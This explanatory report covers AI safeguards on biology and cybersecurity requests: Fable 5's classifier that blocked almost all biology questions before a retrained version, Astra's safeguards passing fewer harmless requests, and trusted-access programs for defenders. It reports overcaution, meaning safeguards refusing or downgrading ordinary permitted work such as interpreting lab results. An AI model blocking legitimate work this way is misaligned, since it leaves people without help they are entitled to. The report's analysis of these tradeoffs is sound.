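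At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new classifier that cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now answer more of users' everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable model, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

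Anthropic says the alternative to the broad block was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The block let people get help with other subjects sooner, but the burden fell on people with biology questions. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement doesn't include a figure for how many it misses. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the improvement came entirely from more accurate classification or partly from accepting more risk.

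OpenAI made a similar tradeoff with Astra. Its safeguards refused more of the dangerous biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, but also let fewer harmless ones through. In SecureBio's test, which OpenAI reported, Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol's. OpenAI also warned before the launch that extra cybersecurity checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including that of defenders and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

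Trusted-access programs reduce this problem by giving vetted users looser limits. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that required writing code to demonstrate a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for defenders, it completed 92%. The protection then depends on knowing who is using the account, and OpenAI includes compromised accounts of trusted users in its threat model.
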